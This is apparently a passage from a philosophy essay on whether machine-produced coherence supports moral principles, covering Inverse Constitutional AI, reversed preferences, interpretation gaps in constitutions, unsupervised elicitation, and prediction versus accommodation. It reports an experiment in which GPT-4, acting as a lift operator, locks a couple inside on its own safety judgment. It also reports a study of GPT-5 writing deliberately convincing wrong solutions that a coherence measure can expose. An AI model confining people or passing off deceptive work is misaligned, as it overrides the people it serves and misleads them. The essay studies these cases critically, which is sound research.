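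The premise that AI can produce moral coherence on demand is therefore well supported for explanations of single verdicts. It is false of the tested models' own verdicts across many cases, at least when they answer without checking their work. It is still only a prediction that AI can find principles that yield a whole set of supplied verdicts. A system of principles that correctly yields several hundred verdicts may therefore still be informative today, but we should first check whether the same model, given the same instructions and number of attempts, fails on scrambled verdicts and on the slaveholder's. We would also have to repeat the comparison with each new model, since newer models may succeed on sets of verdicts that earlier ones could not systematize.

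## Written principles extracted from preference data

Computer scientists have already made a similar comparison, using preferences between chatbot responses instead of moral verdicts. AI companies use these preferences to train and rank their models. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, usually without saying why, so a company can have thousands of choices and little idea why people made them.

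In 2022 researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) did the reverse, starting with people's choices and looking for a short constitution that would reproduce them.

### From choices to principles

Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Generate candidates.** A language model sees one pair of responses at a time, together with the person's choice, and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
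2. **Cluster them.** Because the model considers each pair separately, it suggests many rules that are nearly the same. A program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test each rule.** A model applies every remaining rule to every pair. It reports which response the rule favours, or that the rule is irrelevant.
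5. **Filter.** The program discards rules that do not help to reproduce the choices and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the best few.

A model then reads the finished list and chooses a response from each pair. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the model and the person make the same choice. Choosing at random would give 50% on average. The aim is to find the list of at most n principles with the highest agreement, though the five steps only approximate this.

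Findeis and colleagues set the number of principles at five after a trial on 30 invented pairs that followed three known rules, one of which was to prefer cats to dogs. One principle gave 52% agreement, three gave 75%, five gave 87% and ten gave 90%.

Most of the candidate rules are poor. When Findeis and colleagues picked rules at random instead of testing and filtering them, agreement on one of their harder datasets fell from 66% to 41%. A model can suggest a plausible reason for any single choice, but most of these reasons fail on other choices.

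### Reversed preferences

The main experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of chatbot responses, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues treated the majority's choice as correct. They had GPT-4o write five principles from 65 random pairs and tested the list on 65 others, then repeated this with five more random selections. They also ran the whole experiment with every preference reversed, so that the response most people had rejected counted as correct.

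| Model that applied the principles | Agreement with original preferences | Agreement with reversed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no principles | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, five principles | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no principles | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, five principles | 67.4% | 39.5% |

GPT-4o systematized the reversed preferences almost as well as the real ones. The difference, which corresponds to Selten's index, is about 0.02 and may be chance, since agreement with the reversed preferences ranged from 54% to 72% across the six runs. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for writing the principles and 324 for testing them, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed preferences 61% of the time with the principles and 34% without them.

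This is the closest we have to direct evidence for the premise that a model can systematize opposed verdicts equally well. But each list failed to reproduce about a third of the choices, which is too many for a reflective equilibrium. Some of these errors arise because people disagree about which responses are better. The best automatic judge on the AlpacaEval leaderboard agreed with people only 71% of the time.

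The reversed preferences were also easy to systematize, as a real opposing outlook might not be, because "choose the worse response" covers them all. Findeis and colleagues tried the equivalent of this rule by letting GPT-4o choose without principles and inverting its answers. The inverted answers matched 72.3% of the reversed preferences, more than the five principles did. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few principles favouring bad responses can push the model into an "opposite persona", which then also picks bad responses in cases the principles don't cover.

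One of the two prompts for generating candidates told the model that the person had been looking for bad responses. This hint mattered little, since agreement with the reversed preferences was still 65.9% with a single neutral prompt.

### Lists for different people and different models

Lists for real people with different tastes would be a better comparison, but the evidence on them is thin. Findeis and colleagues wrote three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Agreement with the first user's choices rose from 83% without principles to 93% with them, and agreement with the second user's rose from 89% to 94%. However, the first user made only 12 choices and the second only nine, so the average gains were about one choice for the first user and half a choice for the second.

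They also compared two groups of people born in different regions, using PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations on controversial topics. Principles written for group A matched 77% of its choices but only 38% of group B's. Without principles, GPT-4o matched 58% of group A's choices. The gap between the groups may reflect the style of one model, Mistral 7B, rather than two opposed outlooks, each with its own system. In every choice in group A's data, somebody had preferred Mistral 7B to another model, so a list describing Mistral's concise style would have fitted these choices whatever else the group valued.

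Both of these studies tested their lists on the same choices the lists came from, which can make useless principles look good. Suppose 100 rules each pick a response at random for 65 pairs. The best of the 100 will typically match about 66% of the choices by luck, but only about 50% of new ones. The AlpacaEval results are more convincing because they come from new pairs.

The lists also worked for other models, though less well. Findeis and colleagues took the list that best fitted the reversed preferences in training and gave it to two models from Anthropic. On new pairs, Claude 3 Opus scored 59% with the list, up from 24% without it, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 60%, up from 37%. GPT-4o scored 70% with the same list.

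GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception, with agreement 28 points lower on reversed preferences than on real ones. The lists it used were good enough, since GPT-4o had written them and could apply them with 66% agreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow principles that went against its training, so the gap isn't evidence that the real preferences are more coherent than the reversed ones.

### The same principles, applied in different ways

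Suppose a list has three principles, in this order: save the most lives, keep our promises and put family first. A woman has promised to drive her injured brother to hospital, but in the same time she could rescue two strangers. The first principle favours rescuing the strangers, and the other two favour helping her brother. The list doesn't include a rule for resolving this conflict. If we follow the majority of principles, she should help her brother, but if earlier principles take priority, she should rescue the strangers.

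Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. They divide the work among three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favours, and an executor combines these votes into a choice. When a language model reads a whole list and answers, it acts as annotator and executor at once, and nobody can see how.

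The experiments used six models and three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), with 30 principles in each list. Given the same principles, two different executors, a language model that read the list and a simple majority vote among the principles, agreed on only 73.4% of new pairs. Two executors that chose at random would agree on 50%.

Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both applied a principle to a pair of responses, they gave the same answer about which response it favoured about 73% of the time. (The paper gives 73.0% in its introduction and 72.2% in its results.) When the same model answered twice, its answers matched 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from inconsistency within individual models, which also occurs with moral cases, and the rest comes from different readings of the same words.

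In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 cited the laws and shut the doors to keep them inside for their safety. When told that some time had passed, it cited the same laws and let them out, because it now thought that confining them would do more harm than good.

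### How much of the fit comes from the interpreter

If a model reads someone's principles and reproduces her verdicts, that doesn't show that the principles account for them, because the model might have reached many of the same verdicts without the principles. In the AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4o matched 68.5% of people's real preferences with a list of principles and 72.6% without one.

Clifford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing two ways of applying the same principles to new pairs. The language model matched 64.5% of people's choices, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. They attribute some of the model's success to its own background preferences, which determine what it gives weight to when the principles are vague or don't cover the case.

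In one case, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote 30 principles for AlpacaEval, and at least half of them applied to none of the 128 test pairs. A model that read this list still matched 68% of people's choices, compared with about 62% for the majority vote.

Two very different lists can also do about equally well. On PRISM, DeepSeek's principles favoured responses that showed understanding of the user's concern and attended to relationships. GPT-4o mini's principles included giving advice on managing cash flow and not mentioning earlier failures with a recipe. The first list gave 65.7% agreement on new pairs and the second 66.0%. Advice about cash flow can't be relevant to many conversations, so the model that applied the second list presumably decided most pairs without relying on it.

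Findeis and colleagues had already warned that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that a good fit does not show that anyone used those principles when choosing. They worried that someone could pick whichever list made a demographic group look bad.

A defender of moral principles could reasonably reply that every principle takes judgment to apply. Kant's followers have to decide what counts as treating someone merely as a means, and nobody concludes that his principle is empty. But then both the principle and the judge contribute to the fit with the verdicts. If a model reproduces 90% of a philosopher's verdicts when it has her five principles and 85% when it has none, the principles account for at most five percentage points. We can't make this comparison when a philosopher applies her own principles to her own cases, because nobody knows what she would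 have said without them.

We can make principles depend less on the interpreter. Clifford and colleagues showed a model pairs that a principle got right and pairs it got wrong, then asked for a more precise version with conditions or exceptions. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, and the majority vote's agreement with people on new pairs rose from 60.7% to 64.6%. The revisions therefore improved predictions for cases the model had not seen, even though they added exceptions to fit awkward cases, as trolley theorists do. Different models still disagreed about the revised principles almost as often as before. This is unsurprising, since one revised principle asks for concrete examples "unless they are irrelevant, incorrect, or reduce clarity", and the reader has to decide when those exceptions apply.

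He and colleagues tried a similar remedy on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. They rewrote ambiguous rules, as a legislature might, and separately gave models instructions on how to interpret rules, as courts do. Both changes significantly reduced disagreement among the models, although models that interpret rules consistently could still share a bias.

### Brophy's proposal

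In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy asks what would justify a company in giving a model one constitution instead of another, which is a separate question from whether the principles fit people's choices. He thinks companies judge success mainly by whether a model's outputs look acceptable, and that they should also be able to defend the process that produced the model's principles.

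Brophy proposes a four-phase process. The company first drafts principles from expert advice, public input and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It then asks a varied group of people how the model should behave in particular scenarios and compares their judgments with the draft. Next it checks both against independently supported background theories from ethics, law and psychology. Finally it revises whatever conflicts. A surprising case can change the constitution as well as the model's behaviour, whereas in constitutional AI, as he describes it, the principles usually stay fixed.

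Brophy also suggests an automatic coherence score that would flag conflicts between a model's judgments, its principles and the background theories. If conflicts persisted, people would review the constitution. He warns that such a score could oversimplify moral theories and reward superficial agreement.

The results with reversed preferences make that warning more serious. Findeis and colleagues estimate that each run on AlpacaEval cost about $2.20. If a company can get principles that fit either people's preferences or the opposite preferences for that price, a high coherence score is weak evidence that the preferences were good. The company should at least run its procedure on rival sets of judgments and publish those scores next to its own. It should also name the model that applied the principles, since another model might have given a different score.

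Making principles vague would be an easy way to raise the score. He et al. note that ambiguous wording helps legislators agree, because each can vote for the meaning they prefer. When about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution for an Anthropic model, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that companies should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters of both might accept "treat everyone fairly", but the model would then have to settle their dispute. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may write polished reconciliations of this kind, or use safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must give way.

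Brophy has the beginnings of a better test. He borrows from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished research programmes that make successful new predictions from those that survive by patching their failures. Brophy's example of the second kind is a supposedly aligned model that needs another fix after every round of adversarial testing. A company could test its constitution in rounds, each time writing down what the principles imply about new scenarios before asking people for their judgments. If the constitution needed a new exception every time, there would be little reason to think it had captured what those people think.

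Part of Brophy's case holds even if coherence is easy to produce. He also values the process because it is open to public scrutiny and includes people whom companies might otherwise ignore. A constitution might have some legitimacy because those people helped to write it, much as a law can be legitimate without being the best one available. An equally coherent constitution that a model wrote without them would lack that legitimacy.

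### A test with moral verdicts

To run the same comparison on moral verdicts, we could show a woman 600 pairs of acts and ask which act in each pair is worse. This is feasible, since participants in the kidney study answered up to that many questions in two weeks. We would hold out a random half of the pairs and prepare three versions of the other half: one with her real verdicts, one with every verdict reversed, and one with each verdict decided by a coin toss. Coin tosses are a fair way to scramble verdicts as long as we list the two acts in each pair in random order.

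A language model would then write principles for each version, with the same instructions and the same number of attempts. It could use at most five principles and 100 words. The first principle that applied to a pair would decide it, and if none applied, we would toss a coin. A different model would apply the principles one at a time, without seeing the verdicts or the rest of the list, so it could not weigh the principles against one another.

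We need to specify the format as well as the length, because a rule can be short in one format and very long in another. "Follow the majority of these 31 principles" adds only a few words to a list, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which tests one condition at a time, would need at least 32,768 (2¹⁵) end points to give the same answers.

These results are invented:

| Verdicts | Agreement on the 300 pairs used to write the principles | Agreement on the 300 held-out pairs |
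|---|---|---|
| Hers | 80% | 76% |
| Hers, reversed | 79% | 75% |
| Scrambled | 60% | 50% |
| Those of someone who disagrees with her | 78% | 68% |

The scrambled row shows that flexibility and luck account for 10 points of agreement above chance on the pairs the model was shown, and none on the others. If the model scored well above 50% on held-out scrambled verdicts, we would suspect that it had been shown them. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the 76% agreement with her own verdicts is far above chance, and the five short principles do capture a pattern in them.

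Any list of principles fits the reversed verdicts as well as it fits the originals if we swap its answers, so the reversed row can't show whether that pattern is right. If a model does much worse on the reversed verdicts, the difference must come from the models that write and apply the principles, or from chance. This makes the reversed verdicts most useful for detecting the interpreter's contribution. If her score were 76% and the reversed score 55%, we should suspect that the interpreter already favored her verdicts and was filling gaps in the principles accordingly. We could check by giving it simple rules that go against its usual verdicts, such as "the act that helps more people is the worse one", and seeing whether it followed them.

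The last row is the most interesting because somebody really holds the other person's outlook. Principles of the same length predict her verdicts better than his. This might be because her outlook is more coherent, or because he answers less consistently. To find out, we would ask each of them to judge 60 of the pairs again a week later. If she repeated 90% of her verdicts and he repeated only 75% of his, his principles might predict his verdicts about as well as his inconsistency allows.

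## A search for coherence that recovers correct answers

In the experiments described so far, a person supplied the verdicts and a model looked for principles to fit them. A model can also choose the verdicts itself by searching for the most coherent set. On several tests with known answers, the verdicts it chose were about as useful as the correct ones. This is the strongest evidence that coherence produced by a machine can be a guide to truth.

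### How the search works

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. It uses a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but that nobody has yet trained to act as an assistant. The model receives a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and the search labels each claim true or false without seeing any correct labels. It tries to maximize a score with two parts:

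- **Mutual predictability (P).** We hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and note the probability it gives to the hidden label. We do this for every label and add up the logarithms.
- **Inconsistency (I).** This is the number of times that two labels break a simple rule, such as "two different answers to the same problem cannot both be true".

The total score is U = αP − I, where α is the weight on predictability. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it when the search was rejecting too many labels.

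One of their illustrations uses claims about what is harmless. Here are three similar claims:

1. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
2. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
3. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests that check it.

Exactly one of the first two must be true, which leaves four ways to label the list. The probabilities below are invented.

| Labels for claims 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of each label, given the other two | Mutual predictability |
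|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 | −0.2 |
| False, true, false | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | −0.8 |
| False, true, true | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | −2.2 |
| True, false, false | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | −3.0 |

The first row scores highest. The second row reverses every label but is just as consistent, and it scores almost as high because a model given two reversed labels predicts that the third will be reversed too. The first row scores higher only because the model was trained on a great deal of text in which lying counts as more harmful than honesty.

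Nobody could check every labelling of 2,000 claims, so the search proceeds in steps:

1. Label eight claims at random.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this breaks a rule, try the consistent ways of labelling the clashing pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

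The search occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve. It took two to four steps per claim on average.

The result here depends mostly on the model, and the starting labels matter much less than initial judgments do in reflective equilibrium. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected those labels.

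### Accuracy against human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues trained models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family on the labels the search produced, then tested them on new examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on correct labels or on human labels.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on human labels | Trained on the search's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
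| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

Without any examples, the pretrained models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks, where guessing gives about 50%. On the fourth task, five people hired by Wen and colleagues were right only 60% of the time.

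They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using the search's labels in place of human judgments about which responses were better. A scoring model from the same company gave it about the same average score as an assistant trained with human labels. The first assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

The search's mistakes are not random. When Wen and colleagues added the same number of random errors to correct labels, the model learned less from those labels than from the search's. They suspect that the search's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the search's mistakes would be hard to spot among the other labels.

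### Failures and later tests

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The search did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The search can recover only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

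The logical rules were necessary for some tasks. Without them, the search for helpful and harmless responses almost always ended with every claim given the same label, which makes each label perfectly predictable but uninformative.

Later work suggests that coherence explains only part of the search's success. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that showing a pretrained model examples with random labels closes 53% to 93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. If those accuracies were 50% and 90%, examples with random labels would raise accuracy to between 71% and 87%. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples may show the model what kind of question it is answering. The paper also considers the possibility that the search labels easy claims first and then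 uses them as examples for harder ones.

The results may also depend on the amount of data. With larger training sets, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the simpler methods mostly gained less or nothing, and some fell to nearly chance. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* raises the possibility that internal coherence maximization would also fall behind correct labels with more data. In a comment on the post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, one researcher welcomed the method but later added that follow-up work had left them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

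### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a mathematical explanation of why coherent answers might tend to be right. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The model predicts the first answer on its own, the second given the first, and so on.

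In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on burgers and dip their fries in it, and nobody else uses mayonnaise for either. Half of the others put mustard on burgers and half use another sauce. Whichever they choose, half dip their fries in ketchup and half in something else, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 17.5%. If we ask only about burgers, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, by 35% to 30%. But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3, or −1.7, compared with −2.5 for mustard and ketchup. The most coherent set of answers can therefore be one in which each answer is less popular than the alternatives.

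An efficient code uses about −log₂ P bits for a message with probability P, so the most coherent answers also have the shortest description. Choosing them applies the minimum description length principle, with the pretrained model as the code.

Internal coherence maximization uses a slightly different score, mutual predictability, which measures how well each label can be predicted from all the others. Suppose only 1% of people give a certain pair of answers, but anyone who gives one always gives the other. Each answer is certain given the other, so the pair has the highest possible mutual predictability, the same as mayonnaise for both. Its coherence is only −6.6, because the formula above also counts how improbable the first answer was. The paper links this difference to a dispute about reflective equilibrium. Some philosophers allow beliefs to support one another in both directions, and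 others worry that this is circular. The example gives some support to that worry, since two eccentric beliefs can get the highest score just by predicting each other.

### Why the prior matters

The probabilities that the pretrained model gives to sets of answers, before anyone checks them, are called a prior. The paper's main theorems apply to a search that has some correct labels and looks for answers that fit those labels and are also coherent. How accurate the result is guaranteed to be depends on how many binary digits the prior needs to describe the correct answers. With 20,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives these minimum accuracies:

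| Binary digits needed to describe the correct answers | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 5,000 | 0% |

The guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generated the correct answers. Such a prior gives us a reason to expect answers with short descriptions to be correct, which the earlier guarantee for short principles did not. The paper recommends a pretrained model as the prior because such a model has learned from the largest available sample of data.

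The paper acknowledges limits to what this establishes. The theorem concerns a minimum in the worst case, so another method might do better in practice, and the paper does not test coherence against any alternatives. Internal coherence maximization uses no labelled examples. The paper conjectures that pretraining has in effect already supplied them, but gives only a heuristic argument for this. If the correct answers are less coherent under the prior than a typical set of answers, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

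Its experiments are small but suggestive. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and also wrong ones that it tried to make convincing. A very small model that judged each solution separately preferred the wrong ones. The honest ones scored higher on a measure of how much solutions on related topics, in groups of about five, helped to predict one another. The paper's explanation is that a deceptive solution has to avoid truths that would expose it, so it fits less well with other work on the topic. Nobody has yet shown that this measure would catch a model's unintentional mistakes.

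In another experiment, answers became more alike without becoming more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, then repeatedly rewrote each answer in light of the others. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and the reply to a question about photosynthesis eventually included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose a set-up in which this effect was especially clear.

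### Features that are consistent but not true

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed an earlier method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They hoped to find what a model knows by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, a kind of consistency that they expected few other features to have. They trained a probe, a small program that reads the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The probe reads each question once with "yes" after it and once with "no", and estimates the probability that each version is correct. If we call these probabilities p and q, training tries to minimize:

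(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when p and q add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features satisfy this test as well as truth does. A probe could track any feature that some questions have and others lack, such as containing the letter z. If it sets p to 1 and q to 0 for questions with a z, and p to 0 and q to 1 for all others, both terms are always zero. "Are cats mammals?" contains no z, so this probe confidently answers no and still gets a perfect score. For 100 yes-or-no questions, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers get a perfect score, and only one of them is entirely correct.

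The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Before the change, the probes could tell good reviews from bad ones. Afterward they did no better than chance, and many sorted the reviews by the added word instead.

In a subtler experiment, the text described a character called Alice who dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers when the topic is a company. On that topic, nearly half the probes predicted Alice's answers instead of the correct ones. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

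### Which extra constraints help

Adding more rules of logic would help a little. If a probe's answers also had to follow the rules for "and" and "or", it could no longer sort statements by whether they contain an irrelevant word. But Farquhar and colleagues expect that such rules would remove only the most trivial distractions. A language model has to predict what people of many religions, parties and cultures will write, so it probably represents their beliefs as well as whatever it takes to be true. A probe that picked up any consistent set of those beliefs would also satisfy the rules.

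Wen and colleagues answer that mutual predictability solves the problem. It does favour patterns the model can recognize over arbitrary ones. But a model could learn from a few examples that "Banana" goes with "true", and those labels would then predict one another very well, as would the beliefs of any familiar political group.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used statements from a fact-checking website, where political leaning was unrelated to accuracy. When they asked which statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' politics better than their accuracy. They included a method related to internal coherence maximization that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples in light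 of its earlier labels. They did not test internal coherence maximization itself, but the two methods had performed about equally well in previous work.

A few correct labels can also help. Ten known answers only reduce the 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to 2⁹⁰, but they could rule out Alice if one of them were for a question about a company. Canavan and colleagues combined unsupervised methods with labelled examples from an easier task, which sometimes improved the results, but not reliably.

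### What the search would recover in ethics

We could easily run the same search on moral claims, such as "it is wrong to break a promise for fun" and "it is wrong to eat meat", with rules such as "an act cannot be both required and forbidden". Some set of labels would get the highest score. Whether that set would be evidence about morality depends on what we take the data to be.

A model trained on human writing should have a good prior for people's moral opinions, so the search should predict those opinions well. Its prior for moral truths is good only if human writing already tends to get moral questions right, which is what we wanted to find out. As with unreliable witnesses, the search can only strengthen an existing tendency towards truth.

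The task about helpful and harmless responses is the closest of the four to ethics, and its "correct" answers were the majority choices of four people. A model trained on the search's labels predicted those choices slightly better than one trained on labels from single individuals, which is an impressive result for recovering common opinion.

However, the search does not always return the popular answer. On the second task in the results table, which consists of questions that many people get wrong, the labels from the search were almost as useful as the correct ones. The model's training data presumably contained both the misconceptions and the corrections, and the corrections fitted better with the rest of the data. Moral reformers could hope for something similar, since a minority view might win this way if it is right and agrees with more of what people believe about suffering, fairness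 and respect.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* expresses this hope about slavery, saying that the inconsistency between slavery and the idea of universal human rights exposed slavery's defenders. But the inconsistency did not determine which of the two to reject, since a defender of slavery could have restored coherence by denying that the rights were universal. If a society's books often stated that enslaved people were an exception to those rights, a model trained on the books might need very few bits to describe the exception.

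The choice of prior also brings back the problem of easy coherence. The paper points out that we can choose a prior to favour qualities other than truth. Someone could train one model on Kantian writing and another on utilitarian writing, then run the same search with each. Both searches would probably return coherent labels, but the labels for the surgeon and footbridge cases would differ because the models were trained on different texts.

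With maths problems, we could use an answer key to check which prior was better. Ethics has no answer key that everyone accepts, and Canavan and colleagues warn that without one a method can fail without anyone noticing. Its confidence scores may not reveal the failure either. When they mixed maths solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to happen, every unsupervised method assigned about as much confidence to the political claims as to the maths, although the researchers had wanted intermediate scores for the political claims. A moral realist might reply that some of those claims are true, but would still need a reason to be as sure of them as of arithmetic.

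We could get some evidence from a period whose moral mistakes we think we can now recognize. Suppose someone trained a model only on text from before 1780 and had it label several thousand moral claims. If the most coherent labels condemned slavery, although most of the text accepted it, the search would have done more than reproduce the common opinion of its sources. The claims would also need to include minority views that we still reject, such as the belief that all theatre is immoral, because otherwise a search that just favoured unpopular views would appear to succeed.

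## Bentham's early verdicts as a test of prediction

Nobody has yet trained a model only on old books to see whether it would condemn slavery, but some moral theories are old enough that we can compare their early verdicts with later opinion. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued that sex between men, then punishable by hanging in England, should not be a crime. Most people in Britain now agree with him, and his theory seems to deserve more credit for this than a new theory adjusted to fit present opinion would.

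Philosophers of science call this the difference between prediction and accommodation, and they disagree about whether it matters. A theory accommodates a fact if its author built it to fit that fact. It predicts a fact if it implies the fact and its author did not use the fact to build the theory.

### The case for prediction

In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. He started from four measured wavelengths, and his formula fitted all of them:

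wavelength in nanometres = 364.6 × n² ÷ (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6

If n is 7, the formula gives 397 nanometres. Hydrogen does emit light at that wavelength, though Balmer had not known this. Colin Howson's *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* discusses Carl Hempel's question of whether the extra wavelengths would have supported the formula just as strongly if Balmer had used them to find it.

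Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny proposes a theory after seeing the first part of the data, then predicts the rest accurately. Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If that is all we know, we should expect Penny's theory to predict better in future, because her accurate predictions are evidence that she did not overfit the data, whereas Annie may have.

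But if Penny and Annie propose the same theory, we should be equally confident in it whoever it came from. Whether a theory came before or after the data also makes no difference if we can calculate both theories' scores on Akaike's criterion, which already corrects for overfitting.

### The case against

Howson thought that it never matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first. The strength of the support depends on how the theory relates to the evidence and how probable the theory was beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes his example of an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 600 are black. We then propose that between 57% and 63% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it to fit them.

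Deborah Mayo's work helps explain why this hypothesis is safe when many others built to fit the data are not. She points out that "it was bound to fit, no matter what" could mean two things. The first is that we would have found a hypothesis that fit whatever the data were. This is true of the urn, because we would have proposed a different percentage if we had drawn different tickets. The second is that the hypothesis would have fit even if it were false. This is very unlikely for the urn, since a false percentage would rarely match 1,000 draws. A language model's moral principles could be bound to fit in both senses.

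Howson also explained why successful prediction seems to be stronger evidence than it is. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 20%. The first implies a result. The second has ten equally likely settings, only one of which implies it. If a scientist sees the result and then chooses that setting, that version of the second theory started with a probability of only 2%. Both now fit the result, but the first is still ten times as probable. The difference comes from the starting probabilities, not from when the result became known.

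John Stuart Mill, one of the utilitarians whose foresight people now praise, agreed with Howson. In 1843 he wrote that successful predictions were suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

Patrick Maher replied to this view with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same list of 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Their lists fit the evidence equally well, but most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss. Even if we had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that she could foresee coin tosses, luck would be a far worse explanation, because the probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹. Howson and Franklin, in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, disputed the conclusion Maher drew from such cases,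 but the example shows that a prediction can be evidence about a method we cannot see.

### Which view suits which theory

Howson's view suits cases where we know how a theory was constructed, because we can then check directly whether its author had room to overfit. Hitchcock and Sober's argument matters when we don't know this, because successful predictions then substitute for that check.

Utilitarianism is closer to the first kind. Its principle is one short sentence, and nobody suspects Bentham of adding clauses to fit awkward cases. The dates of its successes therefore matter less than people tend to assume. But if the dates don't matter, anyone who cites Bentham's foresight about sex between men has to give equal weight to the verdict that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, and utilitarianism in its simplest form gets that case wrong.

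A moral system written by a language model is closer to the second kind, because its finished principles don't show how many others the model could have written. Votsis's *Objectivity in Confirmation* quotes Hitchcock and Sober's remark that "Accommodation is easy", and a language model makes it easier. Predictions are therefore more useful for testing such a system, unless its maker has kept every draft and measured how well the same procedure fits scrambled verdicts.

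### What Bentham and Mill wrote

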